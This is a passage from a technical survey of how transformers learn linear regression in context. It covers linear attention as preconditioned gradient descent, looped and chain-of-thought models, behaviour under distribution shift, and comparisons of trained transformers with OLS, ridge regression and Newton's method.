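which is a preconditioned GD step. This holds for every choice of $A_\ell$, trained or random, so in this model "one layer, one step" follows from the restriction. Training only decides which preconditioners to use.

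In their main result, Ahn and colleagues assume that the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and the function's weights have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. They prove that some choices of the form $A_\ell = a_\ell\Lambda^{-1}$, with one number $a_\ell$ per layer, make the gradient of the training loss zero or arbitrarily close to zero. If the layers may also transform the inputs, the corresponding choices combine steps of this form with a rescaling like that of GD++. When all input directions have variance 1, the result is GD++, up to step sizes.

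A point with zero gradient could be a saddle point or a poor local minimum rather than a good solution. Ahn and colleagues show that the loss can have several points with zero gradient, and they don't prove that the ones they describe have the lowest loss. Their only result about the global minimum of a deeper network is for two layers with symmetric matrices and inputs of equal variance. In that case, at least one optimal pair of matrices is diagonal, and a network with those matrices takes two GD steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. None of these results shows that training reaches such a solution.

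Their experiments suggest that it does. They trained three layers with Adam from random starting matrices, on prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions. The matrices converged to multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$, with step sizes of about 0.69, 0.43 and 1.71. A step of size $a$ removes all the error in a direction with curvature $1/a$, so these layers do so at curvatures of about 1.4, 2.3 and 0.6, on a scale where the average is 1. These values span much of the range that occurs in such short prompts. Repeating the last layer alone would make the error grow in any direction with curvature above 1.17, so a layer can be useful in combination with the others without being a sensible learning algorithm on its own.

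### Looped models: which minimum, and why training reaches it

Looping removes this freedom, because every step has to use the same matrix $A$. That makes the training problem simple enough for a stronger theorem. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, prove that the global minimum of the population loss takes $L$ preconditioned GD steps, with a preconditioner close to $\Lambda^{-1}$:

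$$(1-c)\,\Lambda^{-1} \preceq A \preceq (1+c)\,\Lambda^{-1}, \qquad c = 8\left(\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\right)^{1/(2L)}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the matrix on the left is no larger than the one on the right in any direction. As in the one-layer case, the model uses this fixed matrix in place of the inverse of each prompt's own covariance.

The theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. For two loops in 10 dimensions, it requires about 655 million examples, and $c$ falls below 1 only beyond 43 trillion. In experiments with five dimensions, however, $A$ came very close to the identity (the ideal value there) even when the prompt had fewer than five examples.

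Gatmiry and colleagues prove convergence for inputs of equal variance. The idea is easiest to see in one dimension with very long prompts, where $A$ is a number $a$ and each loop multiplies the error by $1-a$. The loss and its slope are

$$\ell(a) = (1-a)^{2L}, \qquad \ell'(a) = -2L(1-a)^{2L-1}.$$

The slope vanishes only at $a = 1$, which is the solution. For the full problem, they prove that

$$\|\nabla \ell\|^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{16}\,\ell^{(2L-1)/L}$$

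as long as the loss is above a threshold that shrinks with longer prompts. Gradient flow therefore cannot get stuck above this threshold. It does slow down near the solution, because the slope becomes very flat. For two loops, their bound on the training time grows tenfold when the target loss is a hundred times smaller.

Two restrictions make the result possible. Gatmiry and colleagues fix the weight that scales each update at 1, which removes the saddle point that complicated the one-layer proof. They also prevent the layer from changing the inputs, so it cannot represent GD++. The theorem therefore covers a more limited model than the looped one in which von Oswald and colleagues found GD++.

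Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gatmiry and colleagues' bound on the final loss is worse than the loss of a single GD step, so it did not establish that looping helps. Huang and colleagues use a sharper estimate of how much sample covariances vary to prove that looping does help when prompt length is proportional to the dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

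In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, a layer looped $L$ times reached roughly the same loss as $L$ separate layers. Von Oswald and colleagues got a different result when they compared ten looped layers with five separate ones, possibly because they used only as many examples as dimensions. With so few examples, curvature varies enormously across directions, so using different step sizes is more useful.

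Models trained with two or five loops also kept improving when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for more loops. But when von Oswald and colleagues repeatedly applied a layer trained for only one pass, its predictions soon diverged, as did GD with the learning rate that was best for one step. Scaling each update by 0.75 made both improve steadily for 50 steps. A layer trained without repetition can therefore carry out a GD step accurately and still be unsuitable for repeated use.

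### Writing out the intermediate estimates

A network can also repeat a layer by generating tokens. In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and the network runs again on everything written so far to produce each new token. Huang and colleagues studied this with one layer of linear attention that has to output the weight vector $w$ instead of a label for a query.

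The prompt contains the examples and a token with the starting estimate $w_0 = 0$. The layer's output becomes a new token, which contains the next estimate. With suitable weights, one pass works as follows:

1. The latest token, which holds $w$ and a constant 1, attends to each example. The attention score is $w^\top x_i - y_i$, the current error on that example.
2. Each example supplies the value $-\eta x_i$.
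3. The layer averages the products of scores and values over the examples and adds the result to $w$.

The new token then contains

$$w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i,$$

which is exactly one GD step. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with $\eta = 0.2$, the network writes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. These are the weights that ordinary GD produced in the earlier worked example, where no token ever contained them. Here anyone can read the estimates from the output.

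Without intermediate tokens, the same layer can again do no better than one GD step from zero. For 20 examples in 10 dimensions, its error is then 35% of the error from always answering zero. In experiments, the error fell close to zero with 10 intermediate steps and kept falling up to 40 steps. In theory, the number of steps needed grows only as $\log d$.

Huang and colleagues also prove that gradient flow finds these weights from a suitable starting point. Unlike Gatmiry and colleagues, they train the value weights as well as the key-query weights. During training the network always receives correct earlier estimates, but during generation it receives its own, so small errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the accumulated error stays small.

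The result is less surprising because the training data contain the GD steps. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues run GD with a fixed learning rate and train the network to predict each successive estimate, with the true weight vector as the last target. The theorem therefore shows that a layer can learn GD from demonstrations, and that the demonstrated steps make it far more accurate than answering without intermediate steps. It does not show that a network trained only on correct answers would write out GD steps. In the looped and multi-layer experiments, by contrast, the networks received no demonstrations.

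### When the noise varies between prompts

All these tasks have noise-free labels. Vladymyrov and colleagues gave each prompt its own noise level, which the network did not know, so the best ridge penalty also varied between prompts, as in Bai and colleagues' mixed-noise task. For $n$ examples with inputs of variance 1 and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best ridge solution is roughly the OLS solution multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. With 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and 0.44 when the standard deviation is 5, so a good algorithm has to estimate the noise level and adjust the shrinkage to match.

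GD++ cannot do this well because its settings are the same for every prompt. In Vladymyrov and colleagues' experiments, it behaved like ridge regression with a single compromise penalty. Linear transformers trained on the mixed data did better, and the only comparable baseline was a tuned version of exact ridge regression.

The trained weight matrices were close to diagonal, and restricting them to be exactly diagonal barely changed the loss. Four numbers then describe each layer:

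| Number | What it controls | Part of GD++? |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega_{yx}$ | The GD step on the labels | Yes |
| $\omega_{xx}$ | The transformation of the inputs | Yes |
| $\omega_{yy}$ | Rescaling of the labels by $1 + \omega_{yy}\sum_i y_i^2$ | No |
| $\omega_{xy}$ | Mixing of the labels into the inputs | No |

A negative $\omega_{yy}$ shrinks the prediction more when the label slots contain large numbers, as they do in noisy prompts. $\omega_{xy}$ takes effect one layer later. To a first approximation, it multiplies the next GD step by $1 + \omega_{xy}\sum_i r_i^2$, where $r_i$ are the errors left after the best linear fit. When $\omega_{xy}$ is negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps, which resembles stopping GD early to avoid fitting the noise. The diagonal model's equations also contain a term that carries over information from earlier gradients, much like momentum in standard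 optimisers.

Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every linear transformer, whatever its weights, keeps a linear model at each layer. The label slot of each example equals some multiple of the original label minus a linear function of the original input. Finding an implicit weight vector in such a network is therefore not evidence that it learned gradient descent, since a random network has one too. The evidence has to come from how that vector changes between layers, and in the noisy task it changes in ways that plain gradient descent does not allow.

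### A rotation in the update

Even with clean data, the best looped model may take steps that point away from the usual gradient direction. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, solved the case of two looped layers in two dimensions exactly, using the same restricted weights as Gatmiry and colleagues. With fewer than 15 examples, the best matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the model takes ordinary GD steps. From 15 examples on, it has the form

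$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a & k \\ -k & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k \neq 0.$$

The extra part adds a component at right angles to the gradient, which rotates the update.

A small calculation shows how this can help. Suppose the curvatures in the two directions are 1.5 and 0.5. Without rotation, the best shared step size is 1, and two steps leave 25% of the error in each direction. If we add $k \approx 0.58$, each step multiplies the error vector by

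$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.29 \\ 0.87 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $M^2 = 0$ apart from rounding, so two steps remove the error completely. Separate layers could achieve the same with step sizes of 0.67 and 2. The rotation partly makes up for having to reuse one matrix.

The right $k$ depends on how unequal the curvatures are, which varies between prompts. This may be why the rotation helps only in longer prompts, where curvatures vary less. In numerical experiments, Ott found similar thresholds for larger models. In six dimensions, the rotation appeared at 39 examples with two loops and at 15 with four. With ten loops, the threshold was $d + 4$ examples.

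The finding is compatible with Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem's bounds are far too loose to rule out a rotation at these prompt lengths. Ott also observed that the best matrix approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$ as prompts grow. The rotation's practical importance is doubtful. It disappeared in preliminary checks once Ott lifted the restriction on the weights, and Ott saw no significant difference between the corresponding parts of the attention matrices in BERT and ALBERT, a related language model that shares weights across layers.

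### When "one layer, one step" is literally true

Linear attention with restricted weights provably learns by gradient descent in context. Ahn and colleagues' layers do so even before training, and their steps may use any preconditioner, including one that rotates the gradient. Huang and colleagues' model takes one step for each estimate it generates as a token, so a single layer can take many steps. Training theory adds most in the looped and chain-of-thought cases, where it identifies which steps the model learns under gradient flow.

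Gradient descent describes unrestricted linear attention trained on noise-free regression well, provided each "step" means a step of GD++. The evidence is strongest for the two-layer looped model, because GD++ with two tuned parameters reproduces its predictions and its weights also match. For five separate layers, the fit uses ten parameters and applies only to the outputs.

When the noise varies, each layer still updates a linear model, but the update also rescales predictions and adapts its step size to the noise, so "gradient descent" becomes a less literal description. If every such rule counts as a variant of gradient descent, the term excludes very little. The same caution applies to a standard transformer, because none of these proofs covers its softmax attention, MLPs or layer normalisation.

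## What do the simplified models predict when the data change?

A formula for a trained model applies to any prompt, so the simplified models give precise predictions for data unlike the training data. One layer of linear attention should work well on new functions but poorly on larger inputs. Models that take several steps should work on larger inputs up to a threshold and fail badly beyond it. Softmax models can behave quite differently from both.

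### New functions and new queries

The trained layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed averages $y_i x_i$ over the $M$ examples in the prompt, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ and applies these weights to the query. If every label triples, so does the prediction. The relative error stays the same, and the squared error rises ninefold. The same holds for OLS, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and any number of GD steps from zero. We therefore can't use rescaling to distinguish these algorithms, but we can rule all of them out if a network's predictions don't scale with the labels.

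Because the layer is linear in the labels, label noise adds a separate term to the prediction. With 20 dimensions, inputs of variance 1, and 40 examples in both training and test prompts, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $0.21\sigma^2$ to the layer's squared error and $1.05\sigma^2$ to that of OLS. The layer shrinks its estimates, which makes it less accurate on clean labels but reduces the effect of noise.

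If the labels are not a linear function of the inputs, the layer's predictions approach those of the best linear fit as training and test prompts get longer. For $y = x^3$ with standard normal inputs, the best line has a slope of 3, so the layer's prediction for a query of 2 approaches 6, while the true value is 8.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer easily tolerates changes of task. This is true for long prompts, but when prompts are short, the direction of the new functions can affect the error. In the earlier example with input variances of 9 and 1 and short training prompts, the layer recovers much less of the second coefficient than of the first. Its relative error therefore grows if the test functions depend mostly on the second input or the queries vary mostly along it.

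Zhang and colleagues also note that the layer predicts zero for a query orthogonal to all the examples. This holds exactly only when all input directions have equal variance. Otherwise, multiplying by $\Gamma^{-1}$ can change the query's direction so that it is no longer orthogonal to the examples.

### Larger inputs

A change in the input covariance is more serious, because $\Gamma$ stays matched to the old one. If the test inputs have covariance $\Lambda'$, the average of $y_i x_i$ in a long prompt approaches $\Lambda' w$, and the prediction approaches

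$$\hat y \to x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\Lambda'\, w.$$

This is correct only if $\Gamma^{-1}\Lambda'$ is close to the identity. Suppose a layer is trained on very long prompts in which the two inputs have variances 9 and 1, and the variances are then swapped. The layer will estimate the first coefficient at one ninth of its true value and the second at nine times its true value.

For the standard task with 20 dimensions, 40 training examples and unit covariance,

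$$\Gamma = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{40} + \tfrac{20}{40}\right) I = 1.525\, I.$$

On a very long test prompt, the layer predicts $1/1.525 \approx 0.66$ times the true value. Doubling the inputs multiplies their covariance by four, so the layer predicts 2.6 times the true value. In general, scaling the inputs by $c$ gives $0.66c^2$ times the true value, whereas OLS gives the right answer at every scale. Zhang and colleagues state the factor as $c^2$, which is the limit for long training prompts.

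The formula also implies that slightly larger inputs should improve the layer's predictions on long prompts, because the increase offsets the shrinkage. The two cancel when the inputs are 1.23 times as large as in training. Beyond about 1.75 times, the layer does worse than always answering zero. An experimenter who tried only small increases could wrongly conclude that the layer is robust to larger inputs.

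### Longer prompts

Adding examples to a test prompt makes the average of $y_i x_i$ less noisy but does not change $\Gamma$. The table shows the layer's squared error on the same 20-dimensional task, divided by the error from always answering zero.

| Examples in the test prompt | Familiar inputs | Doubled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 17.1 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 0.12 | 2.6 |

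The error on familiar inputs never falls below $(1-0.66)^2 \approx 0.12$. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the error has one term of order $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of examples in the test prompt, and another of order $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number in each training prompt. Only longer training prompts reduce the second term. Training on prompts with 400 examples instead of 40 would lower the minimum error from 0.12 to 0.0025.

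These figures are for a layer that divides by the number of examples in the current prompt. If it always divided by 40, its average prediction with 80 examples would be 1.31 times the true value.

### Training on varied inputs

Varying the input covariance during training does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow still reaches the lowest possible loss, but that the resulting layer still fails because it can learn only one matrix to use for every prompt.

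In their example, each input's variance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and all prompts are very long. The best layer multiplies the average of $y_i x_i$ by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]} = \frac{2}{6} = \frac13,$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance. It therefore recovers $\lambda/3$ of each coefficient, which is correct only for inputs with a variance of 3. The compromise lies well above the mean because prompts with large inputs contribute most to the loss. Even with unlimited examples, a third of the error from always answering zero remains. Here the architecture is the obstacle, and more varied data cannot remove it.

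### Functions confined to a subspace

Varied training data can help when the functions change between training and testing. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied one layer of linear attention trained on functions whose weight vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In the limit of long prompts, the trained layer takes a gradient descent step and then projects the result onto the span of the training weight vectors.

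If all the training functions come from one subspace, the layer discards the part of $w$ outside it. Even on very long prompts, its error on functions at an angle $\theta$ to the subspace is therefore $\sin^2\theta$ times the error from always predicting zero. This factor is one half at 45 degrees and one at 90 degrees.

Kwon and colleagues then drew the training functions equally often from two perpendicular subspaces of dimension $r$. They proved that the layer works at every angle between the two, although functions at those angles have zero probability in training. For $r = 5$ and noise-free labels, 100 examples in each training and test prompt are enough to bring the error below 10% of the error from always answering zero, regardless of the number of input dimensions.

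The layer generalises to functions between the two subspaces because, at the weights that training favours, its loss depends on the functions only through the average of $ww^\top$. That average is the same for the two separate subspaces as for a normal distribution spread evenly over both, so the gap between the subspaces does not affect the loss. A more flexible network could learn to identify which subspace a prompt came from, and might then fail on functions between them, but Kwon and colleagues report that GPT-2 models also generalised across the angles.

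### Why repeated steps have a threshold

Several GD steps can correct the mismatch that one step leaves behind. Each step multiplies the error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ (an eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$) by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the error shrinks in every direction only if the learning rate times the largest curvature stays below 2. Scaling the inputs by $c$ multiplies every curvature by $c^2$. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an original curvature of 1, ten steps give:

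| Input scale | $\eta\lambda$ | Error factor per step | Size of error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 276,000 |

Smaller inputs slow gradient descent down, but extra steps can make up for that. When the inputs are too large, extra steps make the answer worse. A one-step model is therefore biased after almost any change of scale, while a multi-step model can still reach the right answer until the inputs are so large that it suddenly diverges.

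The same condition appears in Huang and colleagues' theorem on chain of thought, where one layer writes out successive estimates of $w$. After training on inputs of variance 1, the model still recovers $w$ accurately from inputs with a different covariance if every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of that covariance satisfies

$$\frac{\delta}{\eta} \le \lambda \le \frac{2-\delta}{\eta}$$

for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Multiplying through by $\eta$ gives $\delta \le \eta\lambda \le 2-\delta$, which means that each step removes at least a fraction $\delta$ of the error. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the variances may range from 0.2 to 3.8. The model may also write out more steps than it did in training.

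Huang and colleagues describe this as a requirement that the covariance not be too ill-conditioned, but it also limits its overall scale. If the inputs have a variance of 5 in every direction, their covariance is perfectly conditioned, but $\eta\lambda = 2.5$ and the estimates diverge.

The theorem also holds only if each prompt has enough examples for its curvatures to stay close to the true variances. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, a standard formula for large random matrices gives a largest curvature of about 2.9 even when every variance is 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the method could then become unstable when the inputs are only 1.17 times as large as in training, well below the factor of 2 in the table.

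### Trained linear models outside their training range

Von Oswald and colleagues tested some of these predictions on their trained models. They multiplied either the range of the inputs or the weights of the target function by a factor $\alpha$, with $\alpha = 1$ in training, and kept the GD baseline's learning rate at the value that was best for $\alpha = 1$.

For one layer of linear attention, the trained model and the GD step had the same loss under both changes, and it rose quickly. According to the formula for a GD step, doubling the function's weights in the ten-dimensional task should multiply the loss by 4, while doubling the inputs should multiply it by about 40. The matching losses add little evidence, since the trained weights already matched the construction.

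The deeper models, which had moved from plain GD towards GD++ during training, also followed GD++ on the altered data. This result matters more for the model with five separate layers, because the comparison of its weights was inconclusive. However, von Oswald and colleagues compared only losses in this test, on a logarithmic scale.

### Separate layers can fit the training data too closely

In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) examine a drawback of extra depth for prompts whose covariances differ. They let the curvatures range from 1 to $\kappa$ and ask how many layers a network needs to solve every noise-free problem in that range.

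If the layers leave the inputs unchanged, the number has to grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt\kappa$. With $L$ layers and step sizes $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the share of the error left at curvature $s$ is

$$p(s) = (1-a_1 s)(1-a_2 s)\cdots(1-a_L s).$$

This polynomial equals 1 at $s=0$ and must be close to 0 across the whole range, which is impossible for a low-degree polynomial if the range is wide. The best step sizes give a classical method, Chebyshev iteration. For curvatures from 1 to 100, it reduces the error a hundredfold in 27 steps, while GD with the best constant step size takes 231.

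If the layers may also transform the inputs, the minimum depth grows only in proportion to $\log\kappa$. Fu and colleagues' construction of Newton's method achieves this rate with the same weights in every layer. In both cases, a network of fixed depth must fail on some rescaled version of any problem.

The freedom to choose a separate step size for each layer also makes overfitting possible. Suppose the curvature in training is always either 1 or 10. Two layers with step sizes 1 and 0.1 then remove all the error, since

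$$(1-s)(1-0.1s) = 0 \quad\text{at } s=1 \text{ and } s=10.$$

At a curvature of 5.5, the same product is about −2, so the squared error is about four times that from always answering zero. A looped model that takes two steps at the shared rate of $2/11$ from the earlier GD++ example leaves 67% of the error at both ends of the range and less in between.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove a much stronger version. For certain training distributions, a network with $L$ separate layers can have zero training loss and still make large errors after a shift whose size is of order $Ld^{-1}9^{-L}$. They measure the shift by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, one distribution has to move to become the other. For ten layers, $9^{-L}$ is about 3 in 10 billion. The result shows that zero training loss does not guarantee small errors on nearby distributions. But it is a worst case for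 specially chosen training distributions, so it does not imply that ordinary training produces such fragile networks.

Looped models avoid this problem under the mild condition that training includes enough prompts with large curvatures. The best looped model then also works on most other distributions over the same range of curvatures. This is probably because, under the stability condition, a single step size that is safe for the largest curvature is safe for all the smaller ones. The guarantee does not extend to curvatures above the training range, where the looped model can still diverge.

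### Softmax models respond differently

None of these results covers softmax attention, but Zhang and Cao proved one for their softmax layer, which learned normalised gradient descent for classification. They trained the layer once on normally distributed inputs and then applied it $L$ times in a loop. The test inputs could follow any log-concave distribution with mean zero and some variance in every direction. This class includes the normal, uniform and Laplace distributions but excludes those with very heavy tails or well-separated clusters.

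With high probability, the error in the estimated direction of the separating plane is at most of order

$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha L} + \frac{d\log\rho}{n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the GD teacher and $\rho$ depends on $n$, $d$, the smallest input variance and the required confidence. The first term shrinks with more loops and the second with more examples.

Two facts help explain this robustness. Classification requires only the direction of $w$, so an error in its length does not change the predicted labels. Each softmax step is the learning rate times a weighted average of the vectors $y_i x_i$, so its length is at most the learning rate times the length of the longest input. The estimate therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of loops, whereas a linear model's estimate grows exponentially outside its stable range. The theorem assumes that a plane separates the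 labels perfectly, so it does not cover noisy labels.

Other softmax models are more fragile. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed regression prompts whose inputs come from a set of $K$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, called features. Their one-layer model predicts a weighted average of the labels in the prompt. To be accurate, it has to attend to examples with the same feature as the query, so it works as a lookup rather than a GD step on a linear model.

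Deng and colleagues derive the trained attention scores for a new set of features. The score between two features depends on how well their projections onto the training features align, after removing the part along the average training feature. If the query is perpendicular to all the training features, every score is zero, so attention is uniform and the model averages the labels. The same happens if the query points exactly along the average training feature, even though the new features span the same space as the training features.

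Their formula also gives predictions for intermediate cases. With the settings from their simulations (four features and a training loss of 0.01), the model puts 88% of its attention on the right feature when all the features lie in the training space. This falls to 61% if every feature tilts 45 degrees out of that space, and to 25% at 90 degrees. As a percentage of the error from always answering zero, the squared error rises from 2% to 21% and then to 75%.

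Doubling the length of every feature makes the lookup model more accurate, because it quadruples the scores and so raises the attention on the right feature to almost 100%. The linear layer in the earlier example instead overshoots by a factor of 2.6. Halving the inputs reduces the lookup model's attention on the right feature to 42%.

Deng and colleagues also rotated the internal representations of BERT, a language model, and found error curves similar in shape to those their theory predicts. But BERT was classifying pairs of sentences, a task it had been trained on in the ordinary way, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from examples in a prompt.

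In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a layer whose attention depends only on the positions of tokens. They proved that when this layer is trained to copy a fixed teacher model, it comes arbitrarily close to the teacher's loss on any new data with finite variance. New inputs cannot change where the layer attends, so it avoids the main source of failure in Deng and colleagues' model.

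### Predictions by type of shift

| Shift | Prediction | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Function's weights scaled by $a$ | Answer scales by $a$; relative error stays the same | One linear attention layer; also true of GD from zero, OLS and ridge regression with a fixed penalty |
| Functions at angle $\theta$ to the training subspace | Share $\sin^2\theta$ of the error remains | One linear layer, one training subspace, long prompts |
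| Inputs scaled by $c$ | Answer is $0.66c^2$ times the true value | One linear layer, 20 dimensions, 40 training examples, very long test prompt |
| More examples in the prompt | Relative error falls to 0.12 and stops | Same layer, familiar inputs, averaging over the current prompt |
| New input variances, repeated steps | Error vanishes if $\eta\lambda$ stays between 0 and 2; otherwise it grows | GD with a fixed learning rate, enough examples and steps |
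| Tiny change in input variances, separate layers | Large errors are possible | Specially chosen training distribution |
| New mix of variances within the training range, looped layer | Error usually stays small | Training includes enough prompts with large variances |
| New input distribution, classification | Direction of the plane remains accurate | Looped softmax layer, log-concave inputs, perfectly separable labels |
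| Inputs perpendicular to the training features | Attention becomes uniform | One softmax layer, perpendicular features of length 1 |

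## Which algorithm does a standard transformer seem to run on familiar data?

On data like its training data, a deep standard transformer makes almost exactly the same predictions as ordinary least squares (OLS) when the labels are noise-free, and as ridge regression when they are noisy. Its layers approach that answer much faster than plain gradient descent (GD) taking one step per layer. Both results come from networks trained with a new function in every prompt. When training reuses a small set of functions, a different predictor matches the network better.

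### Comparing predictions with textbook methods

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions in eight dimensions, with 40 examples per prompt. After trying many sizes, they chose a network with 16 layers and a hidden size of 512. They compared its predictions with those of OLS, ridge regression, one GD step, one pass of online GD through the examples, and nearest neighbours.

They also compared the weight vectors that the predictions imply. To find a network's implied weights, they kept the examples in the prompt fixed, supplied many queries, and fitted a linear function to the answers.

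With noise-free labels, the squared difference between the transformer and OLS was below 0.01 on both measures for almost any number of examples. The other methods agreed with the transformer much less. The match with OLS held even with fewer than eight examples, where OLS takes the shortest weight vector that fits. The transformer matches OLS there because the weights of the training functions were centred on zero, which makes the shortest solution the best guess.

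Akyürek and colleagues then added noise. With noise, the best predictor is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the noise variance divided by the variance of the functions' weights. An early version of their paper gives the average squared difference between the transformer and each method on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The table shows these values in units of 0.00001.

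| $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ in the data | OLS | Ridge, penalty 1/16 | Ridge, penalty 1/4 | Ridge, penalty 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 11 | 169 | 483 |
| 1/16 | 13 | 3.3 | 86 | 309 |
| 1/4 | 151 | 82 | 3.3 | 75 |
| 4/9 | 413 | 292 | 68 | 6.1 |

In every row, the closest method is the one with the best penalty for that noise level. Like a match in average error, this is mainly evidence that training worked.

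Smaller networks are more informative because they cannot reach the best predictor. On noise-free data, one-layer transformers were closest to a single GD step, although the match was poor in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS. When the labels are exact, a ridge penalty only makes predictions worse, so the shallow networks' resemblance to ridge regression must come from their limited capacity.

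The resemblance to ridge regression doesn't show that shallow transformers run it. The comparison included only a single step of GD and a single online pass. Stopping GD after several steps from zero also leaves the estimate too small, much as a ridge penalty does, so a shallow network could be running a few steps of GD or of another method that hasn't converged.

### What the activations contain

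Akyürek and colleagues looked beyond the transformer's outputs by training probes on a four-dimensional version of the task. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. They probed for $X^\top y$, which is the sum of each input multiplied by its label, and for the OLS weight vector.

The probes recovered both $X^\top y$, which became readable around layer 7, and the weight vector, which became readable around layer 12. The constructions for GD and ridge regression compute them in the same order. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained with the same function in every prompt, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Those probes recovered $X^\top y$ much less well.

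Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network encodes these quantities nonlinearly, whereas the constructions write them out directly. The results also don't distinguish between the main candidates, because the first GD step from zero is a multiple of $X^\top y$, which also appears in the formulas for OLS and ridge regression. Finally, a successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that later layers use it.

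### Counting iterations layer by layer

Fu and colleagues used Garg and colleagues' standard task and 12-layer transformer to compare how quickly the network and each candidate algorithm approach the OLS solution.

Only the last layer of such a network normally produces a prediction. Fu and colleagues therefore froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer, which gave 12 successive predictions for every query. These improved steadily with depth. They then matched each layer to a number of iterations of Newton's method:

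1. For one layer, they listed its prediction errors at every prompt length from 1 to 40 examples.
2. They made the same list for Newton's method after each number of iterations.
3. They measured the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and averaged it over many prompts.
4. They picked the number of iterations with the highest average similarity.

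They repeated this with GD steps in place of Newton iterations.

Every layer has a best-matching number of steps for each algorithm, so the useful evidence is how that number grows with depth. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations grew by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient descent (GD) steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of GD steps.

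These two patterns are consistent because each Newton iteration squares the error, which has the same effect as doubling the number of GD steps taken so far. A layer equivalent to three Newton iterations therefore multiplies the number of GD steps by eight. If one layer matches 10 GD steps, the next should match about 80 and the one after that about 640. The counts stop being informative in the last few layers because the network and Newton's method have both reached the OLS solution.

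The similarity scores separate the candidates less clearly. The transformer's errors had an average similarity of 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with GD. Fu and colleagues ran the same comparison on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and its errors most resembled those of online GD, with a similarity of 0.954. This shows that the matching procedure does not favour Newton's method for every network that learns regression.

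### Badly scaled inputs

Fu and colleagues also trained and tested transformers on inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. They chose the directions at random for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct the uneven scaling.

On unevenly scaled inputs, the 12-layer transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on evenly scaled inputs. Since GD needs about 2,000 steps on the unevenly scaled inputs, this seems to us the strongest evidence in the study. It rules out one GD step per layer, whether plain or with a fixed preconditioner, without relying on similarity scores.

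### What the matching leaves undetermined

Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They do not claim that it runs Newton's method itself, because BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also progressed in proportion to the transformer's layers. Conjugate gradient and a limited-memory version of BFGS, which use less information about curvature, converged more slowly than the transformer.

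GD++ also remains a candidate, because it can converge as fast as Newton's method. Fu and colleagues count this in favour of their view, since GD++ approximates the inverse implicitly. It could equally support von Oswald and colleagues if GD++ is classed as a form of gradient descent, so the disagreement is partly about what to call GD++.

The measurements have other limitations. A new linear readout can recover information from a layer that the next layer may not use. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the errors, although comparing implied weights showed the same trends. Because all the test prompts resembled the training prompts, the tests could not distinguish two algorithms that differ only on unusual inputs.

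### When training reuses a limited set of functions

In these experiments, every training prompt used a new function. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed set of $M$ weight vectors and used only those throughout training. Each prompt still had new inputs and noise. Their main setup used eight dimensions, up to 16 examples per prompt, noise with a variance of 0.25 and an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer.

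Ridge regression is no longer the best predictor for the training data. The best one is a Bayesian average over the $M$ training functions, weighted by how well each fits the examples in the prompt:

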